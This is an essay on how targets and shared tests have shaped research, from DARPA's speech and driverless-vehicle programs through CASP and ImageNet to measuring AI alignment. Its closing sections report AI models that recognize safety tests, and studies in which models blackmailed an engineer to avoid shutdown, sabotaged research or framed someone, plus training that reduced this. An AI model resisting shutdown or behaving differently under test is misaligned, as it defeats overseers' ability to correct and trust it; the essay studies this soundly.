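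The program looks better in light of what happened later. Harpy combined features of Hearsay-I, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, with features of Dragon, a system by James Baker, then a doctoral student. Dragon treated speech statistically, using a hidden Markov model, which represents speech as a sequence of unseen steps (roughly, the sounds a speaker intends). Each step has some probability of following the previous one and of producing the recorded sound. Dragon contained far less linguistic theory than its rivals, but in Reddy's comparison over a range of tasks, it got 51 percent of sentences wrong, against 69 percent for Hearsay-I. However, it was five to ten times slower.

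Baker and his wife Janet, another speech researcher, founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a dictation program that could recognize continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Statistical methods dominated the field for many years. The linguists at the 1977 panel might have considered Dragon, like Harpy, a way to score well without understanding speech. In this case, the approach that was easier to demonstrate was also the better one to pursue.

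The target deserves only part of the credit. Mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses had developed the theory of hidden Markov models before the program began, and IBM supported important work on statistical speech recognition during and after it. Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped Dragon's probabilities, so the agency's best-scoring system lacked part of the idea that later mattered most. The statistical approach survived mainly because companies and a few universities kept working on it until the agency, which had largely left the field, returned in 1984 with agreed tests.

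Hearsay-II also produced a reusable design, which the target didn't measure. Its parts worked independently and posted their guesses to a shared store of data called a blackboard, where other parts could build on them. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues report in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* that people had adapted this design to problems as different as image analysis and working out the structure of proteins. A funder who compared the two systems only by speed and error rate would have dropped Hearsay-II in favor of Harpy.

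### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on AI and faster computers. To explain the program to Congress, the agency proposed three military machines: an assistant for fighter pilots, a planning system for naval commanders, and the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV), a driverless scout for the Army.

The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the ALV's schedule. The vehicle was to drive on roads at up to 10 kilometers an hour in 1985 and 80 by 1990. It was to begin avoiding obstacles in 1986, starting with fixed, flat-sided objects about 100 meters apart, and to drive off-road in 1987.

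The researchers who would have to meet these dates did not set them. The Good Science Project, drawing on interviews by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, reports that DARPA's Clinton Kelly asked experienced vision researchers what was realistic, found their answers too conservative, and raised the numbers by about 20 percent. The researchers objected, and they and Kelly compromised. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, considered the project "a real stretch".

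The aerospace company Martin Marietta won a contract for $10.6 million over 42 months, with the University of Maryland as its first research partner. DARPA then moved the first demonstration forward by six months, to May 1985. The vehicle followed about 1,000 meters of road at walking pace. Cameras guided it for about 85 percent of the way, and it covered the rest using a prediction from earlier images because it could move faster than its computers could process new ones. In November it passed a harder test, with a sharp curve and a T-junction, at speeds up to 10 kilometers an hour. Its engineers, Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), later reported public demonstrations of up to 4.5 kilometers at up to 20 kilometers an hour.

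Outside demonstrations, the vehicle was much less reliable. Changes in light, shadows or road surface could make it behave differently from one day to the next, and fixing one problem often caused another. The engineers had hoped to find one general method of detecting the road, but it began to look as if they would need many specialized ones. They could spend six months preparing for a demonstration, and for one they ran 400 tests in two months. This left little time to try new methods from DARPA's university researchers, which was supposed to be a major purpose of the vehicle.

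For one demonstration, a contractor supplied an obstacle-avoidance program that worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. The team had met the year's target without learning how to avoid obstacles in general. Spectators probably assumed the vehicle could avoid obstacles in both places, as a human driver usually can, but that assumption fails when engineers have tuned a program to one road.

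Later, the schedule did push Martin Marietta's team toward a real capability. Carnegie Mellon began helping the company install newer software in 1986. The following summer, the vehicle used a planning program from Hughes, another contractor, to choose its own route across open country and drive around gullies, bushes and rocks.

After a demonstration in November 1987, DARPA officials and researchers met to discuss the next phase. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, praised the company's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said its staff were mostly "shopping" for existing techniques to get them through the next demonstration, and that the requirements had little to do with the state of the research. Kanade's university had its own vehicle, so he wasn't a neutral judge, but the company's records of how it spent its time fit his description.

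DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to vision researchers as a shared test bed, but few came. Many preferred to take images from its sensors back to their laboratories, so ending the demonstrations was not enough to get researchers to study driving in real conditions. The test bed would have cost $3 million to $4 million a year, and the Army had never wanted the vehicle. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA canceled it in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

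The cancellation is weak evidence against fixed targets, because the Army might have kept paying for the vehicle despite Kanade's criticism if it had wanted a driverless scout. The parking-lot failure and the months of preparation are better evidence, because they show how the schedule changed the engineers' work.

### Carnegie Mellon's slower vehicle

Ohlander already suspected in 1985 that a contractor under pressure to meet milestones would have little reason to try the newest methods, so he looked for a university to build a smaller test vehicle. He chose Carnegie Mellon, where he had studied. DARPA set aside $1.2 million for the first two vehicles, which the university called NavLab, and funding began in early 1986.

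NavLab had no yearly speed targets. The vehicle was large enough to carry its computers and the graduate students who programmed them, so the students could fix a mistake on the spot and try again. They could also test methods that were accurate but very slow, on the assumption that computers would get faster. Around 1986, NavLab moved at a crawl, according to the program's manager, Chuck Thorpe.

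Before 1988, most steering programs found the edges of the road by rules that engineers had written. That year a student named Dean Pomerleau published a program that instead used a small neural network, which learns from examples. He trained it on about 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, and at first it performed about as well as his university's older methods. By 1990 it was ready for the Pennsylvania Turnpike. In 1995 a successor steered for 98 percent of a drive across the United States, though it failed at night on new asphalt in Kansas that had no painted lines.

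An evaluator comparing the two vehicles in 1987 would have preferred the ALV, which was faster and had already driven across open country. NavLab's advantage took years to appear, much as the Howard Hughes investigators outperformed their peers only after four or five years.

However, the comparison isn't a fair test of yearly demonstrations. NavLab ran for much longer, used better computers as they became available, and had an unusually capable team experienced in building whole machines as well as writing papers. Nobody could have planned on having Pomerleau, and a less talented group without deadlines might have produced very little. NavLab's researchers also had a definite goal, driving on real roads, even though DARPA didn't set a required speed for each year.

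Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests another reason Ohlander's arrangement was sensible. They recommend giving easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people, so that a reward for one doesn't draw time from the other. Martin Marietta could prepare the demonstrations that Congress and the military wanted, while Carnegie Mellon tried methods that weren't ready and passed on what worked. DARPA came close to this arrangement in 1986 and 1987, and the ALV made its best drive near the end of that period.

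### Go/no-go reviews and university research

At times, DARPA's directors have pressed researchers harder for results. George Heilmeier ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, when it decided not to continue the speech program. He required anyone asking for money to answer a list of questions, now called the Heilmeier catechism. They include who will care if the project succeeds and what the midterm and final "exams" will be.

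The pressure had started before him. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent connection to a military function. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a harsh assessment of AI, and a panel of American researchers then raised some of the same questions about DARPA's work. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. Funding for AI at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford didn't fall much, according to the National Research Council, but researchers felt constrained because DARPA asked for more interim reports and tangible results.

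Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2009, relied heavily on go/no-go reviews, in which the agency ends projects that have missed their milestones. These reviews often came 12 to 18 months into a program. The Good Science Project adds that Tether made many decisions depend on whether one of the armed services had reserved money to continue the work. DARPA's funding for university computer science fell from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, while its total spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million, according to figures that the agency gave the Senate and *The New York Times* reported in 2005. The universities' share fell from 39 percent to 21 percent.

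Short reviews could well have contributed. A doctoral student needs about five years, so a professor who hires one for a project that may end after 12 months puts the student's career at risk, while a company can move its engineers to another contract. But DARPA also attributed the fall to more classified work after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to programs Congress had ended, and to a shift from basic research toward weapons development. The figures don't show how much each factor mattered or whether the research got worse.

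The same director also approved the desert races for driverless vehicles, which university teams dominated. The races had a strict target, but DARPA gave the teams the route only about two hours before the start. Teams couldn't tune a vehicle to that road in advance, so they had to build one that could handle desert roads in general.

### What targets paid for and exposed

Without the targets, there might have been much less money for anyone. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office in the early 1980s, wanted to fund better computers and AI and let the applications follow. He thought it was foolish to promise specific machines by specific dates, because nobody could predict how the research would go. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, believed Congress would never pay for a "technology base" it couldn't picture. Cooper built the proposal around the three machines, and Congress funded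 it.

Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Most of the growth went to applied work, but DARPA's spending on basic AI research also rose, from about $22 million to $36 million. The yearly budget for its main vision program grew from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. NavLab, which avoided yearly demonstrations, was part of this expansion, so it probably got its funding because of the vehicle that had them. But when contractors later missed the program's well-publicized milestones, government interest shifted from AI to other uses of fast computers, such as weather prediction.

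Demonstrations can also show researchers that a method doesn't work. Before the ALV, vision researchers had mostly worked on concepts and isolated images. Ohlander expected that trying their ideas on a moving vehicle would reveal the weaknesses sooner, and it did when the ALV had trouble with shadows and changing light. The pilot's assistant passed its demonstrations in 1988 and 1989, the first in a simulator that took three hours to process 30 minutes of flight. It then failed to progress toward real aircraft, partly because it couldn't reliably recognize other planes' maneuvers. Its Air Force managers wrote in 1991 that building such a complex system had uncovered many gaps for researchers to fill, though they learned this mostly from trying to use the system after it had passed its demonstrations.

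The Navy's planning system was the clearest success of the three. DARPA set up a test room at Pearl Harbor, near the fleet's headquarters, and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Navy officers used each new version and told the programmers what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some planning that had taken 15 hours. The developers could hardly satisfy these officers without building something useful to the Navy, because the officers were the people who needed the plans. Planning was also an easier problem than driving, since the software didn't have to interpret camera images.

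Researchers later made similar arguments for and against the regular tests in DARPA's language programs. Language Industry Monitor's *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (1993) quotes a participant at a 1992 workshop who feared frequent evaluations were encouraging researchers to "hug the shore" instead of trying risky, long-term ideas. Remko Scha, a former BBN researcher, thought the agency's great achievement was making researchers focus on specific problems and back up their claims. But he also suggested leaving the groups alone for about five years so that new ideas could appear.

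Four years after the newsletter said that the 1970s speech program had produced no meaningful technical advance, Baker's company released its dictation program. Kelly said at the ALV's 25th anniversary that many "seeds of where we are today" came from that program, including the first use of a laser scanner to guide a driverless vehicle, as FlightGlobal reported. He started the program, so he would be likely to think well of it, but early failures of this kind do look better once someone builds on them.

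### How much a few cases can prove

These cases can show that a fixed target sometimes distorts research, but not how often. Even if only 37 percent of all programs had serious distortion, three programs picked at random would all have it about one time in 20. Historians also didn't pick these programs at random, since a program that failed makes a better story than one that met a sensible milestone.

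The details within each program are stronger evidence than the number of programs. The Hearsay-II tests compared the same system on an easy grammar and a harder one, so differences between the teams can't explain the result. The same ALV software worked in one place and failed in another. These observations support the mechanism in Holmström and Milgrom's model fairly directly. They are much weaker evidence about whether the researchers would otherwise have used the time better, which is the question that matters most to a funder. Dragon and NavLab suggest that good alternatives existed, but people remember them because they succeeded.

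A funder can check for this problem without giving up targets. Once a team has passed, the funder can change something that shouldn't matter and test again. If the score drops sharply, the team has learned how to pass that particular demonstration. DARPA could have asked people to speak to Harpy in their own words, or driven the ALV to the nearest parking lot. Either test would have cost very little compared with the program. The check works only when the funder knows which changes shouldn't matter and can observe the result, as anyone can when a vehicle has to avoid a box.

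## When have shared tests moved a field forward?

After the dispute over Harpy's results, DARPA stopped relying on a single test at the end of a program. When it returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it regularly had competing teams transcribe the same set of new recordings, and a government standards office counted their mistakes. Researchers call this a shared test, or the common task method, and it provides some of the best evidence that measurement can speed up hard research.

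A shared test shows which of several methods works best on the same problem, whereas a fixed target shows only whether a team has passed. Researchers can therefore learn from a shared test even when every team does badly.

### How a shared test works

The organizers publish data, such as recordings with correct transcripts, that every team can use to build its system. Nobody can win by choosing easier material, which was a problem in DARPA's 1970s program, where each team supplied its own grammar. The organizers also keep a second set of items hidden until the systems are finished. A system that has only memorized the published examples will do badly on the hidden items.

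Participants in a shared test agree in advance on how to score it. In speech recognition the score is usually the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "show all ships near Hawaii" and the system writes "show small ships near a Hawaii", it has made two errors in five words, a rate of 40 percent. The score is crude because confusing "a" with "the" counts as much as confusing "north" with "south". But people can compute it without first agreeing on what it means to understand speech.

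A judge with no team in the contest scores the entries. The organizers repeat the test every year or two with new items, and after each round the teams meet to explain how their systems worked, so a losing team can adopt the winner's method before the next round. The US standards office later ran a similar contest for text search, called TREC. It asked participants to sign a form promising not to advertise their results, so that they would treat the meetings as research rather than marketing.

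### Pierce's complaint and DARPA's reply

In a 1969 letter, John Pierce called the goal of speech recognition research unrealistic and wrote that the field attracted money much as schemes for "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer" did. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems, watched them fail for obscure reasons, and learned nothing simple or certain. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research based partly on interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that Pierce's criticism largely ended American funding for computational work on language until 1986, apart from DARPA's program in the 1970s.

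DARPA's usual way of judging AI research gave Pierce's readers little reason to change their minds, so a manager who wanted money for speech recognition in the 1980s needed better evidence. Some program managers lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded, and the researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. These managers therefore watched for signs of nervousness in the speakers and the audience.

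Koch and Peterson credit the idea of a regular contest to Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, and the first contest, in 1987, to his colleague Charles Wayne. This time DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the rules beforehand. The National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) acted as judge. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes the bureau's plan to use both recordings from a shared database and live speakers. The bureau also put recordings of 420 people on a CD-ROM, the first time anyone in the United States had distributed speech data that way.

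The early contests settled a long-running argument. Carnegie Mellon entered a system that relied on expert-written rules, and BBN entered one that used hidden Markov models, the statistical method James Baker had tried in the 1970s. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's system won narrowly in 1987, and the statistical approach won decisively in 1988, when five more teams took part.

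In the first task, people read aloud questions about naval ships, drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. In 1988 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, which also used hidden Markov models, got about 6 percent of the words wrong. The best systems of the mid-1990s got 3.6 percent wrong. By then DARPA had replaced the task, after five years, with a harder one that had an unlimited vocabulary and included spontaneous speech, as Doddington describes in *CSR Corpus Development*.

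Later tests used radio broadcasts and telephone calls. On recorded telephone conversations, the best systems of the mid-1990s got about 43 percent of words wrong, compared with about 4 percent for people. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 percent on such conversations, about the same as professional transcribers.

Faster computers and much larger collections of recorded speech explain much of this improvement. The contests probably contributed most by spreading good ideas. The National Research Council reports that every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached commercial products. Groups from AT&T, the University of Cambridge and the French laboratory LIMSI also took part, so the contests influenced research that DARPA did not fund.

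### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 1994 a group of biologists started a contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), to find out how well computers could predict the shape.

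CASP uses the delay between determining a protein's structure and publishing it. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains that laboratories that have determined a structure, or are about to, tell the organizers before they publish it. The organizers release the amino acid sequence, and teams submit predicted shapes, typically within three weeks. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental result without knowing which team made each one. The organizers pick proteins that are harder than average, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

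The main score is the global distance test, which runs from 0 to 100. As *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* describes, assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one, find the percentage of the chain's central carbon atoms within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the width of an atom.) A prediction with 40, 65, 85 and 95 percent of its atoms within those distances would score about 71. Because the score averages several distances, a roughly correct shape gets some credit and an accurate one gets more.

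For years, even the best teams in the contest did poorly on the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from. The top team's typical score on these was about 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind entered a program called AlphaFold, which scored just under 60. Its successor, AlphaFold2, scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold2's median score across all proteins that year was 92.4, about as close to the published structure as a second experiment might come.

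*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that the margin was so large that one assessor wrote that the team was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". The assessors could check using a test protein whose structure nobody knew, so nobody could have leaked it. A laboratory had collected X-ray data on the protein years earlier but had never worked out its shape, and AlphaFold2's prediction allowed the laboratory to interpret the data. John Moult, one of CASP's founders, told the closing conference that the problem was solved for single protein chains, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

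CASP gave DeepMind, a company from outside the field, a well-defined problem to work on, and then gave biologists a reason to believe its results. The contest didn't supply the ideas behind AlphaFold, although earlier rounds had shown the value of comparing related proteins across species, which AlphaFold relied on. DeepMind also had plenty of computing power, methods from other areas of AI, and about 170,000 structures that biologists had deposited in a public database over decades. If someone had evaluated CASP in 2016, its quarter century of contests would have looked like weak evidence for shared tests.

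The organizers have since added harder problems. In the 2024 round, 110 research groups made predictions for 101 targets, as Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Scores for single proteins had barely changed since 2022, probably because most predictions were already as accurate as the experiments. Other areas were much further behind:

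| Problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Several proteins bound together | Leading groups highly accurate on slightly more than half of targets |
| RNA, a molecule related to DNA | Poor unless a similar structure was already known |
| Molecules that switch between shapes | Poor, with one accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape |
| How strongly a drug binds to a protein | Right order for about 71 percent of pairs of drugs, where guessing would give 50 |

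Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main difficulty in predicting RNA structures is probably a shortage of known structures to learn from. A shared test can reveal such a shortage but can't fix it. Sociologists also got poor predictions in the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, which drew 160 entries. Entrants used 15 years of interviews with more than 4,200 families to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best entry scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had lost a job. The contest was well run, but the interviews may not have recorded what mattered, or these outcomes may depend heavily on chance.

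### Checking ImageNet with new images

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labeled by what they show. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, including 90 breeds of dog. Programs made five guesses per picture and were marked right if one of them matched the label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. The biggest step came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries by about 11 percentage points. Its win led much of the field to switch to neural networks.

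In much of the later research, people tried thousands of programs on a set of test images whose answers were public. Scores can rise this way without the programs getting better. Suppose a team makes 1,000 versions of a program, each of which would get half of all possible questions right, and tries them all on the same 1,000 questions. By luck alone, the best version will score about 55 percent. If the team publishes that version, it will seem to have gained five points, but the gain will disappear on new questions.

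Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this effect by collecting 10,000 new images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, drawing photos from the same website and a similar period, and giving the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. They then tested programs from a decade of research on the new images, this time allowing one guess per image.

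Every program did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points for most. AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 percent, and the best program from 82.9 to 72.2. But the order of the programs hardly changed. A simple formula predicted the new score well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A program that was 10 points better than another on the old images was about 11 points better on the new ones. Later programs lost slightly fewer points on the new images than earlier programs did, whereas they should have lost the most if researchers had merely been tuning programs to the old images.

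The new images seem to have been somewhat harder. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the original images using ratings of how well each picture fit its label, but each picture was rated by only a few people, so some unclear pictures got good ratings by chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, collected more ratings and corrected for this. After the correction, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

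ImageNet was therefore a good guide to which methods were better, but a poor guide to how well any of them would do elsewhere. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe further evidence for both points. Six important methods from the ImageNet years ranked in the same order when researchers trained and tested them on a deliberately different collection of images. But small distortions of an image could make accuracy fall sharply. A researcher choosing between two methods mainly needs the ranking, while a hospital deciding whether to trust a program with its scans needs to know how accurate it will be.

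Flaws in its labels also eventually made the test less useful. About a fifth of the images, such as a picture with both a dog and a mailbox, have more than one reasonable label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that when people relabeled the images more carefully, several programs agreed with the new labels more often than ImageNet's own labels did. Beyond that point, a higher score could just mean that a program had learned to repeat ImageNet's mistakes.

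### What shared tests cost

If everyone can see which method scores best, most people will start using it. Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers AI researchers published on different methods from 1993 to 2018, and found that work on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013 while work on the alternatives stagnated. Koch and Peterson partly blame the shared tests, because the safest choice for a researcher whose career depends on beating the best score is to make a small improvement to the leading method. The tests also favored companies that could afford bigger networks and more data.

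Neural networks might have taken over anyway because they worked better, and counting papers can't distinguish between the two explanations. Shared tests have also helped unpopular methods gain acceptance. Neural networks were unpopular in 2012, as statistical speech recognition had been among linguists in 1987. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without tests like ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept neural networks.

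A shared test helps an unpopular method that already works well, but it can disadvantage one that needs another ten years of development. Such methods need support before they can win. In the 2000s a small group of researchers kept working on neural networks, partly with money from CIFAR, a Canadian organization that funds long-term research. The 2024 protein contest gives a more recent reason to keep supporting older methods. The best RNA predictions came from a group that combined AI with physics-based modeling, and a similar combination did unusually well on antibodies. Most other groups had built their systems around AlphaFold.

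Researchers also tend to stop reporting what the test doesn't measure. Machine learning papers often used to include a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, which gave researchers a reason to develop methods that needed little data. Tables of final accuracy have largely replaced these graphs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) argues for bringing shared tests to more of science and engineering, and proposes scoring each method on several objectives. That would help, but judges could disagree about how to rank a team that wins on one objective and loses on another, a problem that a single score would avoid.

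Good scores can also give people too much confidence. Speech systems in ordinary use typically made two to four times as many errors as they did in the official evaluations. In drug design, researchers commonly count a prediction as a success if it places a molecule within 2.5 ångströms of its true position. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding which compound to make next would want accuracy closer to 1 ångström. Only about half of the predictions from AlphaFold3, the next version of the program, met that standard in 2024.

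### What a shared test needs

Comparing these contests with some of the targets that worked out badly suggests three conditions for a good shared test.

| | Does the score track the goal? | Are the test items unseen? | Does the test change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech evaluations | Fairly well | Yes | Yes, to harder speech every few years |
| CASP | Very well for single proteins | Yes, often unknown to anyone outside one laboratory | Yes, new proteins every two years |
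| ImageNet | Well for rankings, poorly for accuracy elsewhere | Only partly | Hardly at all |
| Netflix Prize | Less and less as the business changed | Yes | No |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Poorly | No, engineers practiced on the demonstration road | Yes, every year |

A shared test's score has to track the field's goal. This is easiest when someone can obtain the right answer independently of the contestants, as when a person transcribes a recording or a laboratory measures a protein.

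Test items also have to stay unseen. This has become harder because developers train language models on much of the internet, which may include the questions or something very similar. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares this to ranking students when some have crammed for the exam and others haven't. It suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test, which makes the ranking fairer but doesn't show how the models would do without practice.

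Organizers have to renew even a good test once most teams get nearly everything right, because it stops being informative. Changing the test makes it harder to compare results over time, since a 10 percent error rate on telephone calls is a much greater achievement than the same rate on sentences read aloud. CASP avoids this problem partly by continuing to test single proteins alongside its newer problems.

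A fourth condition is that the thing under test must behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. The table omits this condition because every case meets it. The people who built these systems reacted to the tests, but a protein's shape doesn't depend on whether a contest is under way, and AlexNet couldn't detect that an image came from a test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars did not meet this condition. From 2009 the company sold cars in the United States with software that recognized the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The government had a neutral laboratory and measured grams of pollution per mile, which was very close to what it cared about, but the cars still passed for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring the exhaust during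 ordinary drives. Developers whose AI models can recognize a safety test have a harder job, because they need a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

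## Can progress on AI alignment be measured well enough to set targets?

Even if developers could build a safety test that models can't recognize, they would still have to decide what it should measure. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but adds that researchers can now measure common failures such as deception. A funder could therefore set a target for how often a model lies under pressure. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a much more capable system would do what people intend, and researchers disagree about whether meeting many narrow targets would bring them closer to that.

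### The dispute over concepts and experiments

Some researchers think the field isn't ready for targets because it hasn't settled its basic concepts. They often call it "pre-paradigmatic", after the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of young sciences whose members don't yet share an understanding of their subject. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, complained in a 2024 essay that most of the field resembles the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On this view, researchers pick problems that produce quick results, which attract money and students, while the problems that will determine whether a very capable system is safe get little attention.

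Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). If he is right, today's models could score perfectly on alignment tests while the main difficulty, aligning later models, remained unsolved.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls for measurement to replace much of alignment theory, which it describes as reasoning from large future risks down to research problems. It calls this a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding work on machine learning. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, has also moved toward measurement. It used to aim at reverse-engineering models, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says the team now works directly on safety problems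 and measures its progress by experiment. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, recommends "proxy tasks" that researchers can test on today's models, and describes the case studies that persuaded him in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now favors research likely to help within about 18 months, partly because Claude and other systems have already misbehaved in ways that need explaining.

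Some historical cases support the experimenters. Bell's physicists realized how much minority carriers mattered only after an experiment had surprised them. Engineers improved steam engines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out, in 1824, what limits their efficiency. But those engineers could measure how much water an engine pumped for each bushel of coal, which was very close to what mine owners wanted. They could make progress without a theory because they had a good measure. The dispute is about whether alignment researchers have one.

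The streetlight complaint is also weaker than it sounds. Researchers in every field prefer problems they can solve, and this is often sensible because the solutions help with harder problems later. The complaint holds only if solving tractable problems teaches researchers little about the important ones. They can partly test this by fixing a failure they can measure and checking whether the model also behaves better in situations they didn't train it for.

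### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether scores on existing safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) would rise anyway as companies made models more capable. If so, a company could train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety. The researchers call this "safetywashing".

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and combined them into one capability score per model. This score was a weighted average of the tests, with the weights chosen to make the models' scores differ as much as possible, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation in the results. They then compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means that the more capable of two models always did better on safety,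 and a negative correlation means that it tended to do worse. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| What a model had to do to score well | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognize right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoid repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| Hold conversations that another model rated highly | 79% |
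| Treat groups alike in decisions such as awarding a scholarship | 33% |
| Refuse harmful requests that another model had disguised | −43% |
| Avoid telling users what they wanted to hear | −67% |
| Lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability or the computing power used in training. A target based on one of these benchmarks would mostly reward companies for what they were already doing. A target for reducing flattery could have achieved more, since the more capable models of 2024 were worse at avoiding it.

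A small change in the formula can decide which kind of benchmark researchers get. Suppose they want to know whether a model's confidence is justified. If it gives its answers a confidence of c and is right a fraction r of the time, its average squared error, known as the Brier score, is

(r − c)² + r(1 − r).

The first term measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy, and the second shrinks as a model that is usually right gets more accurate. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 95 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. Lower is better, so the overconfident model beats the perfectly calibrated one. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 percent for a measure based on the first term alone.

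As Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random numbers would have one too. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for safety research. Ren and colleagues class GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as a capability test because its correlation was 78 percent. But its creators intended it partly for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from a model that knows more than they do. These experiments measure how much a supervision method helps with a given model, so it doesn't matter that better models answer more of the questions correctly.

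Ren and colleagues reply that researchers soon forget rules like "compare methods on the same model". For example, they say Google DeepMind reported one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included that part as an ordinary question-answering test. This is good evidence that companies misuse such scores in public, but it doesn't show that careful experiments with the same questions are worthless.

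The study is weaker evidence against theory. Researchers had argued plausibly on both sides about which benchmarks would track capability, and their arguments predicted the correlations poorly. However, the study left out areas without well-established benchmarks, such as detecting hidden triggers in a model, so it can't test Wentworth's claim that the neglected problems are the important ones. Ren and colleagues still think speculation is useful for spotting possible failures. The correlations also change over time. One test in the sample used questions chosen to fool the best language models of its day, but by 2024 its scores rose with capability about as closely as scores on any ability test did.

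### When training on the test fixes only the test

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which some models, faced with fictional dilemmas, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. An obvious remedy was to train Claude on many similar dilemmas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how well this worked.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced an ethical dilemma and behaved well. Its rate of misbehavior on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22 to 15 percent. They then used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much of this text, it fell to about 1 percent.

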